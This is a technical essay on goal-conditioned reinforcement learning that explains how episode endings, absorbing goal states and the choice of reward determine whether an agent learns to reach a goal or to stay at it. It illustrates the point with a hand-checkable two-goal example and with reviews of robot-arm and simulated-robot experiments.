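# Episode endings, absorbing goals and agents that reach a goal without staying

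## What a goal-reaching task leaves open

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the result of each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. A large branch of the field involves training agents to reach goals, such as putting a robot arm's fingertip on a target or stacking blocks in a certain order. Training is usually divided into episodes, each running from a starting state until the environment resets.

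Suppose a trainer instructs the arm to put its fingertip on a target, and the arm does so. The instruction "reach the target" doesn't specify whether the fingertip must stay there. In ordinary life, that depends on what the touch is for. Ringing a doorbell takes a moment's contact, while stopping a leak with a finger takes as long as the leak lasts. In training, the trainer settles the question, sometimes without noticing it, by arranging what happens after contact. The episode may end, the trainer's model may hold the fingertip at the target whatever the motors do, or the episode may continue with the arm free to stay or move away. Whether the agent learns to stay at its goal or only to touch it depends on that arrangement and on how the rewards fit with it.

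### States, rewards and values

A state is a full description of the environment at one moment; for the arm, it includes the angles and speeds of the joints. An action is what the agent does in one time step, such as applying a torque at each joint. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number.

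The agent tries to maximise the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even if the rewards never stop. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. No learner can wait forever to measure it. Many methods instead exploit the fact that the return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the learner moves its estimate for the old state towards the target

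y = r + γV(s′)

where V(s′) is itself only the learner's current estimate. This use of an estimate in place of rewards not yet seen is bootstrapping. The term γV(s′) stands for everything that could still happen after the step, and an ending removes it.

### A goal is usually a region

A goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as an extra input, so one policy can serve many goals. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single function V(s, g) to estimate the return for any state and goal, including goals it had not been trained on.

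Such a goal rarely specifies the whole state. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025), a paper on choosing practice goals for hard tasks, counts a goal as achieved in every state within a set distance of it, and the distance may depend on only some parts of the state, such as position. *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2025) mentions a goal that consists of the position of a robot's centre of mass, whatever its limbs are doing. The goal region is the set of states that satisfy the goal. If position alone defines the region, it contains states of any speed.

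Suppose the arm's tolerance is one centimetre and its controller acts fifty times a second. A fingertip at rest on the target is in the goal region, and so is one crossing the target at one metre per second. At that speed the fingertip travels two centimetres per time step, so it will be outside the region by the next step unless the motors can brake it almost at once. A goal state is holdable if some course of action keeps the agent in the goal region indefinitely. The resting fingertip is in a holdable state if the motors can carry the arm's weight, and the moving one probably isn't, but both pass a test based only on position.

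### Ending an episode and paying zero forever

True termination is an ending that is part of the task, such as checkmate in chess, after which no further reward is possible. A time-limit cut-off is different because the trainer imposes it while the task could have continued.

The return of an episode that terminates has finitely many terms, but the formula above has infinitely many. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) describe the standard way to reconcile them in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, which is to treat termination as entering an absorbing state. An absorbing state is one the agent can never leave, and in this one the reward is zero on every step.

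Ending an episode is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with zero reward. If an agent earns 1, 1, 1 and the episode ends, its return is 1 + γ + γ². If it enters the absorbing state instead, every later reward is 0, so the return is the same. The one-step target is also the same. The value of the absorbing state z must satisfy V(z) = 0 + γV(z), so V(z) = 0 when γ is below 1. The target for the last real step is therefore y = r + γ·0 = r, which is what a learner uses when it stops bootstrapping at a termination.

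*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) shows how to do without the imaginary state by letting the discount depend on the transition, meaning the old state, the action and the new state. Its example is a chain of three states in which every step gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends when the agent moves right from the third state. White represents this ending as a transition from the third state back to the first, with a discount of 0. The return multiplies each reward by the discounts on all the transitions before it, so the zero removes every later reward. The agent continues into its next attempt, but its return is the same as if the episode had ended.

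The zero has to be attached to the correct transition. If White attaches it to the third state, the total penalty for moving right from the second state appears to be 1, because the sum leaves out the final step. If she attaches it to the first state, moving left from the second state also completes the task.

### Two meanings of "absorbing goal"

The phrase "absorbing goal" can describe two different reward streams. In one, the agent receives a reward for arriving, then enters the zero-reward state and receives nothing more. In the other, the agent can't leave the goal and keeps receiving the goal reward at every step.

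*GCHR* (2025), a paper on learning goal-reaching from fewer trials, explicitly uses an "absorbing-goal formulation", in which an agent that enters a goal state remains there regardless of its actions. The paper uses this assumption to connect values mathematically with the probability of reaching a goal, then defines a distribution over the states in which the agent first arrives. For the arm, the assumption would mean that a fingertip crossing the target at full speed stops there instantly.

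Paying once and paying forever sound like very different incentives. They turn out to favour the same policies. Suppose the agent first enters the goal region on step k. With a reward of 1 and then termination, its return is γᵏ⁻¹. If the model locks it in and pays 1 per step from then on, its return is

γᵏ⁻¹ + γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + … = γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ)

which is the same quantity multiplied by a constant. Multiplying every return by the same positive constant cannot change which policy comes out best. Both arrangements amount to a first-arrival reward, a reward that depends only on when the agent first enters the goal region. Braking earns the arm nothing in either case, since the episode is over or the model does the holding.

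Letting the agent leave the goal changes the task, provided that the trainer also rewards staying. The episode and the physics continue after contact. With a per-step goal reward, given on every step the agent spends in the goal region, a fingertip that shoots across the target is rewarded for a step or two, while one that stops there is rewarded until the episode ends. The agent can then get more reward by arriving later and more slowly. If the trainer lets the episode continue but rewards only the first contact, the agent again has no incentive to stay.

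### The ending as part of the task

The arm's mechanics don't determine which of these arrangements to use. Schaul and colleagues make the choice part of the goal. Each goal has its own reward function and its own discount function, and the discount is 0 exactly in the states that are terminal for that goal. All goals share the same transition probabilities. The same doorway in a maze can therefore end the task for an agent whose goal is the doorway, while an agent whose goal is in the next room can pass through it. In their experiments with states as goals, the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal, and the discount there is 0.

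The discount at the goal could instead be 0.99, with the same reward function. If the environment allows the agent to remain at the goal, it then receives another reward of 1 for each further step there. An agent that stays now earns up to a hundred times what it earned before, and an agent that leaves gives up most of that. So the reward function alone does not determine whether the task is to reach the goal or to stay there.

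White concluded that the environment and the task need separate definitions. The environment consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, and a task adds its own rewards and discounts. A taxi in a small grid world shows how much the discount can matter. The taxi has to pick up a passenger and deliver them. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, and turning adds a small penalty that doubles with the passenger aboard. White computed the best policy for three versions that differ only in how they discount the future around the pickup.

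- With a discount of 0 on the pickup itself, the taxi minimises its turns on the way to the passenger and ignores which way it will be facing afterwards. It delivers the passenger for a total of −8.
- A discount of 0.1 on the pickup lets a little of the later cost count in the earlier choice. The taxi approaches from a better side and finishes with −7.7.
- With a discount of 0 attached to the state "at the pickup platform with the passenger aboard", the taxi never delivers anyone. It drives one cell away and comes back, over and over, because each return to the platform cuts off all the costs that would have followed.

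The gap between −8 and −7.7 is small and the example is a toy, but circling is the best policy for the task as that version defines it. White obtained these policies by running the computation for a very large number of iterations, so too little training is not a plausible explanation for the circling taxi.

### What current papers assume

Work from 2025 and 2026 follows no common convention, and the choice often sits in a line of definitions without any discussion.

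Several papers end the episode when the agent reaches the goal. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) penalizes the agent by 1 per step and makes goal states terminal. The paper is about classical planning, which looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal state. There, a tower of blocks stays built once the agent has finished it, so ending the episode at the goal makes little difference. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, uses a termination function that equals 1 if and only if the agent has reached the goal.

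In Diaz-Bone and colleagues' method, neither the objective nor the data collection requires the agent to stay at a goal. The reward is −1 whenever the agent is outside the goal region, which on its own would penalise leaving the goal as much as not having reached it yet. But the value function counts only the steps before the agent first arrives, and episodes end at the target goal. While gathering data, the agent pursues easier practice goals, and once it reaches one it acts at random until the episode ends. That is reasonable for a method whose purpose is exploration.

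*ViSA* (2026) instead sets the reward to (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is the goal, so the value is a discounted measure of how much of the future the agent spends there. Its formal definition of the problem has six elements, none of which is a set of terminal states. An agent that reaches the goal on the next step and stays forever has a value of 1, while one that reaches it on the next step, leaves and never returns has a value of 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99. The paper nonetheless describes the objective as learning a policy that can *reach* a given goal. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) defines its reward in the same way and cites earlier work going back to 2020.

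In other papers, the formula for the objective fits both reaching a goal and staying there. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), on robot controllers that take in camera images and written instructions, defines a reward of 1 whenever the robot is within a tolerance of its goal and sums the rewards over an unlimited number of steps. The robot receives this reward at every step it spends at the goal if the episode continues after success, but only once if success ends the episode.

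The ambiguity also affects what a goal-conditioned value means. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) describes this value in two ways, as a measure of the expected number of steps to the goal and as a scaled estimate of how densely the agent's future states fall on the goal. Leaving the goal after reaching it lowers that density but doesn't change the number of steps the agent took to get there.

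In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023), the reward doesn't match the test of success. The paper counts a goal as achieved if the agent is there at the end of the episode, but its reward for goal-conditioned learning adds up over every step at the goal. An agent that stays at the goal for most of the episode and leaves just before the end would collect nearly all of the reward and still fail.

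Serris and colleagues, unusually, state the choice outright. They write that reaching a goal can be "terminal or not depending on the task at hand". A maze task ends when the agent gets to the goal position, while a pole-balancing task requires the pole to stay at equilibrium until the episode ends. Their formula for the return includes this choice by multiplying each reward by a factor that is 1 until the agent has been in a terminal state and 0 from then on. The set of terminal states depends on the goal. The reward for arriving still counts because the factor drops to 0 only on the following step. The goal states are in the terminal set for the maze but not for the pole, so the pole task keeps giving rewards for as long as the pole stays up.

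## A worked example: two goal states, one of which cannot be held

This invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how the way an episode ends changes what an agent learns. The world has two goal states, A and B, and the discount is 0.9. From the start, one path leads to A in 2 steps and a separate path leads to B in 5. At A, every action leads to a dead end outside the goal region, and the agent can never leave that dead end. At B, one action keeps the agent in place and another takes it back one step along its path.

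The agent can therefore hold B but not A. Reaching A is like the fingertip crossing its target too fast to stop, except that the agent gets no second try. A designer who wants the agent to stay at the goal wants it to go to B.

### Five versions of the task

The reward on the first step is not discounted, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 on the second step and 0.9⁴, or 0.656, on the fifth. If the reward continues on every later step, the total is ten times as large, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The table gives the return for walking straight to each goal state and, at B, staying there if the episode continues.

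| Version of the task | Return via A | Return via B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 on first arrival, then the episode ends | 0.9 | 0.656 | A |
| Model holds the agent at the goal and pays 1 per step | 9 | 6.56 | A |
| Reward 1 on every step at the goal, no ending | 0.9 | 6.56 | B |
| Reward −1 outside the goal and 0 on arrival, then the episode ends | −1 | −3.44 | A |
| Reward −1 outside the goal and 0 at the goal, no ending | −9.1 | −3.44 | B |

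The best policy goes to A if the episode ends on arrival or the model keeps the agent at the goal. It goes to B if the agent has to keep itself at the goal and the rewards continue.

Using penalties instead of positive rewards makes no difference here. Ståhlberg and Geffner describe both as typical in planning, where the agent receives either a reward only at the goal or a constant penalty until it solves the problem. Subtracting 1 from the reward on every step turns the first scheme into the second and, over an endless run, lowers every return by 10. The penalty returns are therefore 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 and 6.56 − 10 = −3.44.

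With an ending, the penalty returns are 9 − 10 = −1 and 6.56 − 10 = −3.44, each 10 less than the return from the model that holds the agent. The reward after an ending is zero, the same as the penalty scheme gives for each step at the goal. Ending the episode at A therefore gives the agent the same return as staying at A forever. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the same ending gives the agent nothing for the time after it arrives. Both calculations distinguish A from B only by distance, so the nearer state has the higher return.

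*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* interprets a goal-conditioned value either as a step count, in which case the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, or as a density, in which case it need not end there. The paper's reward is −1 away from the goal and 0 near it. The last two rows of the table use this reward, and going to A returns −1 if the episode ends on arrival and −9.1 if it doesn't. An agent that never reached any goal would get −10, so without an ending, reaching A briefly improves the return by only 0.9.

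### Releasing the agent

Suppose the trainer now puts the agent in a world where it cannot stay at A. An agent whose training episodes ended at the goal, or that was trained in a model where it could stay at A, reaches A on step 2 and the dead end on step 3. It is at the goal after 1 of its first 100 steps, while an agent that went to B and stayed would be there after 96. Both pass a test that measures only whether the agent ever reached the goal, and the agent that went to A passes sooner.

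The trainer might not notice the error from the returns either. The agent trained with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, where the episode ended, expected a return of 0.9 and gets 0.9. Its estimate was accurate, but for a different task from the one the designer had in mind. The agent trained in the model that held it in the goal state expected 9 and gets 0.9 under a per-step goal reward, so comparing the two numbers reveals the error.

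A per-step goal reward doesn't guarantee that the agent makes the right choice. For a general discount γ, going to A is worth γ and going to B is worth γ⁴/(1 − γ), so the agent chooses B only if γ³ is greater than 1 − γ, which requires a discount above about 0.68. At 0.5, A is worth 0.5 and B only 0.125, because the agent places so little weight on the future that reaching A briefly is worth more than staying at B permanently. Moving B farther away can also make the agent choose A. At a discount of 0.9, the agent would still choose B if it were 23 steps from the start, but would choose A if B were 24 steps away.

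### Rewards outside the goal

The table also assumes that the agent receives no positive reward outside the goal region. *SCoCaT* (2026), a paper on spacecraft docking, includes a proof in which this assumption fails. The proof uses a far state, a boundary state that gives a reward R on every step, and an absorbing goal that gives no reward. An agent that enters the goal after k steps at the boundary receives R only k times, so for any positive R it does better to hover at the boundary forever.

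The same thing happens in the A/B world if the trainer adds a reward of 0.2 per step in the state just before B, perhaps to encourage progress. The agent reaches that state on step 4, and waiting there forever is worth 0.2 × 0.729 × 10, or about 1.46. If the episode ends on arrival at a goal with a reward of 1, going into B is worth about 0.80 and going to A is worth 0.9, so the best policy never enters either goal. With a per-step goal reward and no ending, going into B is worth about 6.71, which is more than waiting is worth.

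An agent can choose the boundary over a goal that keeps giving reward if the training method discounts the future more heavily at the boundary. *SCoCaT* examines a method that does this when the agent violates a constraint, such as a limit on docking velocity. With an ordinary discount of 0.99 and the extra termination discount of 0.3 that the paper uses for docking velocity, only 2.3 percent of the goal's value remains. A boundary reward larger than 2.3 percent of the goal reward is then enough to keep the spacecraft outside.

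### Splitting time at the goal into arriving and staying

A general result explains the table. Take a single goal state g and a fixed policy. Let D(s) be the discounted time at g for an agent that starts in state s, meaning the expected sum of γᵗ over all times t at which the agent is at g. Let T be the time of first arrival, with the clock at 0 in the starting state. Then

D(s) = E[γᵀ] × D(g)

where E denotes the average over the possible runs, and γᵀ counts as 0 in a run that never arrives. The first factor depends on how soon the agent arrives. The second is the discounted time at g counted from g itself, so it depends on what happens after arrival.

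To prove this, take one run that arrives at time T. Before T the agent isn't at g, so those steps add nothing to the sum. Each visit from T onwards happens at some time T + u and has weight γᵀ⁺ᵘ = γᵀ × γᵘ, so the run's total is γᵀ times the sum of γᵘ over these visits. At time T the agent is at g, and neither the environment nor the policy depends on how the agent got there, so the average of the sum of γᵘ is D(g), whatever the value of T. Averaging over all the runs gives the product.

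The second factor is at least 1, because an agent that starts at g is there at time 0. It is at most 1/(1 − γ), its value for an agent that never leaves. If A were the only goal state, the factors would be 0.9² = 0.81 and 1. For B they are 0.9⁵ = 0.590 and 10. The products are 0.81 and 5.90. The table lists these values divided by 0.9, which are 0.9 and 6.56, because it gives the first action's reward a weight of 1.

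Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) prove this identity for goal-reaching agents in *Learning Temporal Distances*, but it comes from older probability theory. *A basic model of mutations* (2018) calls it "a classical probabilistic identity" and uses it to calculate average passage times between states. *Asymptotic Expansion of passage probability for finite-range random walk on Free Groups* (2025) lists it among the classical properties of random walks and sets the arrival factor to 1 when the walk starts at its destination.

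In reinforcement learning, the discounted time over all visits to a state is called the successor representation, and the expected discount at the first visit is called the first-occupancy representation. *Learning Hidden Subgoals under Temporal Ordering Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the second to Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani and uses it to find intermediate goals that an agent must reach in a set order. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) explains the difference as one between reaching a goal as often as possible and as quickly as possible.

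Myers and colleagues use the identity to remove the staying factor. They wanted a measure of distance between states, and their first candidate took the logarithm of discounted time at the goal. In the A/B world, that candidate would put B 5 steps away and A about 24, because the agent spends so little time at A. They therefore subtract the goal's distance to itself, which leaves only the arrival factor and puts A at 2 steps. This distance is right for an agent passing through A on the way to somewhere else, but it would mislead one looking for a place to stay.

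### Why a single goal state causes no conflict over the route

With one goal state, a first-arrival reward and a per-step goal reward lead to the same routes. The first-arrival reward depends only on the arrival factor, F(s) = E[γᵀ] for a start in s, while the per-step goal reward depends on F(s) × D(g). They could conflict only if arriving sooner reduced the time spent at the goal afterwards.

It can't. Consider an agent at g that takes one action, and let q be the average of F over the states where it might land. The agent counts 1 for being at g now, and everything later comes from its next arrival at g, so

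D(g) = 1 + γq × D(g), which gives D(g) = 1/(1 − γq).

A higher q means more time at the goal. Improving F in the states around g can only raise q, since an agent that leaves g then gets back sooner. A policy that makes F as large as possible from every state, and chooses the action at g with the highest q, therefore maximises both F and D(g), so it is best under both rewards. Conversely, if a policy takes an inferior route from some starting state, replacing its behaviour away from g with the best routes raises F from that state without lowering D(g), so the original policy did not maximise time at the goal.

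The rewards differ in whether the action taken at g affects the value. Myers and colleagues note that the arrival time does not depend on which action the policy chooses at the goal. The agent has already arrived when it makes that choice, so a first-arrival reward gives every action at g the same value. Suppose B is the only goal. If the agent stays there, D(B) is 10. If it steps back and then takes its fastest route to B again, it is there on every second step, and D(B) is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Both policies are optimal for first arrival. If B also had an action leading to the dead end, a policy that took it would be optimal for first arrival too, but its D(B) would be 1.

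### Why the agreement fails for a goal region

When several states count as the goal, the agent's future after arrival depends on which of them it enters. The single product becomes a sum over entry states:

discounted time in the region = Σₓ E[γᵀ, entering at x] × D(x)

Here E[γᵀ, entering at x] counts only runs that enter the region at x, and D(x) is the discounted time spent in the whole region, starting from x. *Topology of the support of the two-dimensional random walk* uses a sum of this kind to relate first arrivals to later visits, with a separate factor for the later visits from each site where the walk can first enter a set.

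A first-arrival reward adds up the same terms with every staying factor D(x) set to 1. In the A/B world, A then scores higher than B, 0.81 to 0.590, because only the arrival weights count. With the true staying factors of 1 for A and 10 for B, B scores higher, 5.90 to 0.81. The proof for a single state does not apply here because the route affects both the arrival weight and the staying factor.

The discount limits how much the agent can lose this way. Let F be the highest possible first-arrival value. An agent that achieves F spends at least F of discounted time in the region, since it is there on arrival, and no policy can spend more than F/(1 − γ). The best policy for staying therefore spends at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much discounted time there, which is 10 times as much at a discount of 0.9 and 100 times at 0.99. In the example, it spends 7.29 times as much.

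The agreement holds again if the staying factor is the same for every entry state. *GCHR* guarantees this inside its model by making every goal state absorbing, which gives each one the maximum factor of 1/(1 − γ). Its claim that maximising value is equivalent to maximising the discounted probability of reaching the goal depends on this. *GCHR* also assumes that an agent can get from any state satisfying the goal to any other. In navigation, for example, a robot at a given location can change its speed and heading.

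That second assumption rules out A's dead end, but alone it doesn't make the entry point irrelevant, because recovering from a bad entry can be slow. If a 3-step path from A to B replaces the dead end, an agent that passes through A still reaches B on step 5, and its return under a per-step goal reward rises to 7.46. If the path takes 10 steps, going through A returns only 4.04, and the direct route is better again at 6.56. An agent with a first-arrival reward goes to A in both cases.

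### Indifference and preference

An agent trained to reach a goal can therefore fail to stay there in two ways. It can reach a state it could hold, such as B, but be indifferent to staying because training gave it no reason to choose the action that keeps it there. Or it can prefer A, which it can't hold, because A is nearer, and by the time staying matters, no available action would help.

The two failures call for different remedies. If the agent is merely indifferent to staying, the designer can add a controller that takes over on arrival and holds the position, without changing how the agent gets there. That controller would not help at A, because A cannot be held. The designer instead has to change which goal state the agent enters, by changing the training objective or the definition of the goal. To tell the failures apart, the designer can place the agent in a holdable goal state and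 see whether it stays, then check separately which goal states it enters on its own.

A test with simulated robots shows how much staying at a goal depends on the physics. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) extended a method that estimates the distribution of first-arrival times and penalizes each step until arrival. Their version requires the agent to satisfy the goal for k steps in a row, so k = 1 is the original objective. They ran episodes of 1,000 steps and recorded whether the agent ever reached the goal region and how many steps it spent there.

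Three agents were trained with the same objective at k = 1, using networks 32 layers deep. A four-legged robot in a maze reached its goal every time. It ran in fast, overshot slightly and turned back, and still spent more than 800 steps in the goal region. A humanoid robot also reached its goal every time, but it lunged at the target, fell over and spent almost no time there. An arm that had to push a cube to a target succeeded about 90 percent of the time by hitting the cube so hard that it overshot and spent almost no time at the target.

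The A/B world suggests why. The overshooting four-legged robot is like the agent that steps back from B, because it is still on its feet and its policy for reaching the goal takes it back. The fallen humanoid is in something like the dead end after A. Its failure looks like a preference for entering the goal in a state it could not hold, because slowing down in time would have delayed its arrival.

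The result depended on k. At k = 32 the humanoid slowed down on approach, and with the deepest networks it spent nearly 600 steps at the goal. In a separate comparison using 16-layer networks, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues estimated the probability that the agent was outside the region at each time after it had met the requirement, and took the highest. For the humanoid this was close to 1 for every k up to 8, then about 0.75 at k = 16 and 0.43 at k = 32. For the arm it was already about 0.30 at k = 4. A cube stays put once the arm has placed it gently, while the humanoid has to keep balancing.

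Requiring the agent to stay at the goal for k consecutive steps would also correct the choice between A and B. With k = 2, A never satisfies the condition, so the agent goes to B. But if A held the agent for three steps before sending it to the dead end, k = 2 would make A the better choice again.

A reward for time at the goal doesn't determine how a learner will behave. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) defines the objective as the discounted share of the future that the agent spends at the goal, which is a per-step goal reward. It compares ten loss functions, the formulas a network minimises in training, for learning this quantity. One of them, DPO, adapted from preference training for language models, was among the best at getting agents to the goal at least once, but its agents tended to stay there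 for less time than those trained with the other leading losses. Time near the goal alone cannot show whether these agents reached it in states they couldn't hold or left states they could have held.

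## A robot arm trained under three versions of the same task

In the A/B world, an agent whose training episodes end on arrival goes to a state it cannot stay in. An experiment with a simulated robot arm seems to show the opposite. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the arm on three versions of the same task. Agents whose episodes ended at the target later stayed there longer than agents that were rewarded for every step at the target.

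### One arm, three rewards

The arm has two links and moves in a flat plane. It is supposed to bring its fingertip quickly to a randomly placed target and remain there. The agent observes the fingertip's position and velocity and its offset from the target, and it sets the torque at each of the two joints. An easy version of the task has a large target and a hard version has a small one. The three training schemes differ in their rewards and endings:

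- **Distance reward.** The agent receives 1 on every step on the target. Elsewhere it receives a penalty equal to its distance from the target. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps.
- **Contact reward.** The agent receives 1 on every step on the target and 0 elsewhere, again for 1,000 steps. This is a per-step goal reward.
- **Minimum time.** The agent receives −1 on every step, and the episode ends when the fingertip is on the target with near-zero velocity.

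A minimum-time agent continues to accumulate penalties after it runs out of time. The arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it was, and the agent receives an extra penalty for the reset. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

Vasan and colleagues trained all the agents with the same algorithm, soft actor-critic, and the same settings, including a discount of 0.99. They did 30 independent runs per scheme. Soft actor-critic learns a policy and value estimates together and gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. Over 500,000 training steps, the distance agents learned fastest and the contact agents somewhat more slowly. The minimum-time agents learned most slowly and most erratically.

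### Arriving sooner and staying longer

The final test reversed that order. Vasan and colleagues ran each policy for 500 episodes of 5,000 steps and measured the average time it took to reach the target and the average number of steps it then spent there. The last column of the table is calculated from these two averages.

| Task | Training scheme | Steps to the target | Steps on the target | Share of steps off the target after arrival |
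|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Distance reward | 56.88 | 4,173.55 | 15.6% |
| Easy | Contact reward | 49.64 | 4,033.12 | 18.5% |
| Easy | Minimum time | 18.5 | 4,491.82 | 9.8% |
| Hard | Distance reward | 70.15 | 4,006.95 | 18.7% |
| Hard | Contact reward | 72.37 | 3,824.78 | 22.4% |
| Hard | Minimum time | 42.97 | 4,289.21 | 13.5% |

On the easy task, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast as the others. Vasan and colleagues say they were about twice as fast on the hard task, although the averages give a ratio of 1.6 to 1.7. The minimum-time agents also spent 282 to 464 more steps on the target. Vasan and colleagues describe this gain as more than 500 steps, which is larger than any gap in their charts. The charts show standard errors over the 30 runs but don't print their values.

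Arriving early accounts for little of the extra time on the target. On the easy task, the minimum-time agents reached it 31 steps before the contact agents but spent 459 more steps there. Most of the gain must come from what happened after arrival. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues separate the same two influences in a bound on time at the goal:

average time at the goal ≥ (1 − p) × (H − average arrival time)

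Here H is the length of the episode, and p is the highest probability, at any step, that an agent that has already arrived is outside the goal region. When H is 5,000, cutting 31 steps from the arrival time hardly changes the right-hand side, but lowering p by 0.1 can add almost 500 steps to it.

### What stopping costs

The minimum-time agents learned to stop because their episodes could not end until they stopped. To see how much difference this makes, suppose a fingertip starts at rest 10 centimetres from its target, can accelerate or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and acts fifty times a second.

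The fastest way for the arm to just touch the target is to accelerate all the way. Over a distance L at acceleration a, this takes √(2L/a), which is 0.2 seconds or 10 steps. The fingertip arrives at one metre per second and overshoots. The fastest way to stop on the target is to accelerate for the first half of the distance and brake for the second. This takes 2√(L/a), which is 0.28 seconds or about 14 steps. Stopping takes √2 times as long as touching for any distance and acceleration.

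If the episode ended on any contact, the total penalty would be −10 for touching the target and −14 for stopping at it, so the agent would learn to overshoot. With the velocity condition, crossing the target at full speed doesn't end the episode. The fingertip takes another 10 centimetres to brake and then has to come back, which brings the total to about 34 steps and the penalty to about −34, compared with −14 for stopping on the first approach.

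This kind of overshoot comes from residual velocity, the speed the arm still has when it enters the goal region. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues point out that minimising arrival time typically leads to "bang-bang" control, in which the motors always push at full force in one direction or the other. The fingertip that stops also uses bang-bang control, but the push reverses direction halfway.

The experiment therefore doesn't refute the reasoning behind the A/B world. The minimum-time reward is still a first-arrival reward and gives the agent no reason to prefer one holdable state to another. But with the velocity condition, fast crossings no longer end the episode. The states that still end it are mostly like B, since an arm that has almost stopped can usually stay where it is.

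The agents probably didn't drift away afterwards because they had learned to correct small movements off the target. Their training never covered what to do after stopping on the target, because the episode ended there. But they had learned to come to rest on it as quickly as possible when they were moving over it or were just beside it. An arm that starts to drift during the test soon enters one of these states, and the policy brings it back. This is an inference from the design, but it fits agents that are on the target most of the time without being perfectly still.

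### The missing comparison

Vasan and colleagues did not run the simulated arm with an ending that ignored velocity, so their experiment can't isolate the cause of the longer stays. The minimum-time scheme differs from the contact scheme in its reward, in whether episodes end at the target and in whether speed matters. Two more versions would help separate these differences. One would give −1 per step and end the episode on any contact. The other would keep the 1,000-step episodes and give a reward of 1 only when the fingertip is on the target and nearly still.

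Vasan and colleagues' experiments on real robots come closer to the version that ends on any contact. The agents saw through a camera, and an episode ended when the target filled a set share of the image. This was 1.5 percent for a UR5 industrial arm reaching towards a red blob on a screen, and 12 percent for a Franka arm moving its wrist camera towards a bean bag. Neither task description includes a velocity condition. The UR5 policies were tested on 2,500 episodes of 500 steps and the Franka policies on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The minimum-time policies were slightly faster than policies trained with a dense reward and stayed on the target longer.

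So ending an episode regardless of speed doesn't always produce an agent that leaves the goal. But these goals were probably easier to hold than the simulated one. The image threshold has no upper limit, so a camera that overshoots towards the bean bag still satisfies it as long as enough of the bag stays in view. The Franka agent also commands a velocity for each joint, so it can stop by commanding zero, whereas the simulated agent has to time its braking torques. The robot tests compared minimum time only with a dense reward and had no contact version.

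When Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues required only one step in the goal region, the four-legged robot recovered from overshooting and the humanoid didn't. A two-joint arm in a plane cannot fall over, so if its episodes ended on any contact, it might overshoot and return like the four-legged robot. The velocity condition would then matter less than the mechanics above suggest, but only the missing run could settle this.

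### Why the agents rewarded for staying held less well

The contact reward favored reaching the target quickly and staying there. With a discount of 0.99, staying on the target forever earns a return of 100, and arriving 31 steps later reduces that by about 27 percent. But when Vasan and colleagues scored all the policies by the contact reward, the minimum-time policies did better than the contact policies, so the contact agents had not found the best policy for their own reward. When scored by the distance reward, the minimum-time policies also beat the distance policies on the hard task, while the two were about equal on the easy task.

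Vasan and colleagues also tested the contact agents and the distance agents on the minimum-time task. Both did poorly because they struggled to reach near-zero velocity at the target, which suggests that they had not learned to stop there. During their own training, they had received the same reward whether the fingertip was moving or still on the target. Speed reduced their reward only if it later carried the fingertip off the target, and they could usually return and collect the reward again.

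The agents also differed in how often they practised from a new start. In 500,000 steps, an agent with 1,000-step episodes gets 500 starts. A minimum-time agent that needs 20 steps per episode gets as many in 10,000 steps. Having fewer starts may explain why the contact agents approached the target so slowly. It is a weaker explanation for why they held their position poorly, because an agent that reaches the target after 50 steps has most of the episode left to practise staying there.

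Holding may be hard to learn because each mistake is small compared with the total. An agent that slips off the target for one step loses 1 out of a value near 100, and a neural network's estimate can easily be wrong by that much. For a minimum-time agent close to the target, the remaining penalties total only −1 or −2, so one wasted step makes a large difference. *AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer et al., 2025), a benchmark of reaching and pushing tasks for many different robot bodies, reports a related difficulty in its reaching task. Rewards rise sharply once the agent stays at the goal, and the change in scale destabilises value learning.

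Two changes raised the average score of one type of network on a simple arm. Compressing the returns to a roughly logarithmic scale raised it from 8.83 to 32.84. Replacing continuous actions with a set of discrete ones, which makes "don't move" easier to learn, raised it to 64.15. The score measures closeness to the goal over the whole run, so it reflects faster approaches as well as steadier holding.

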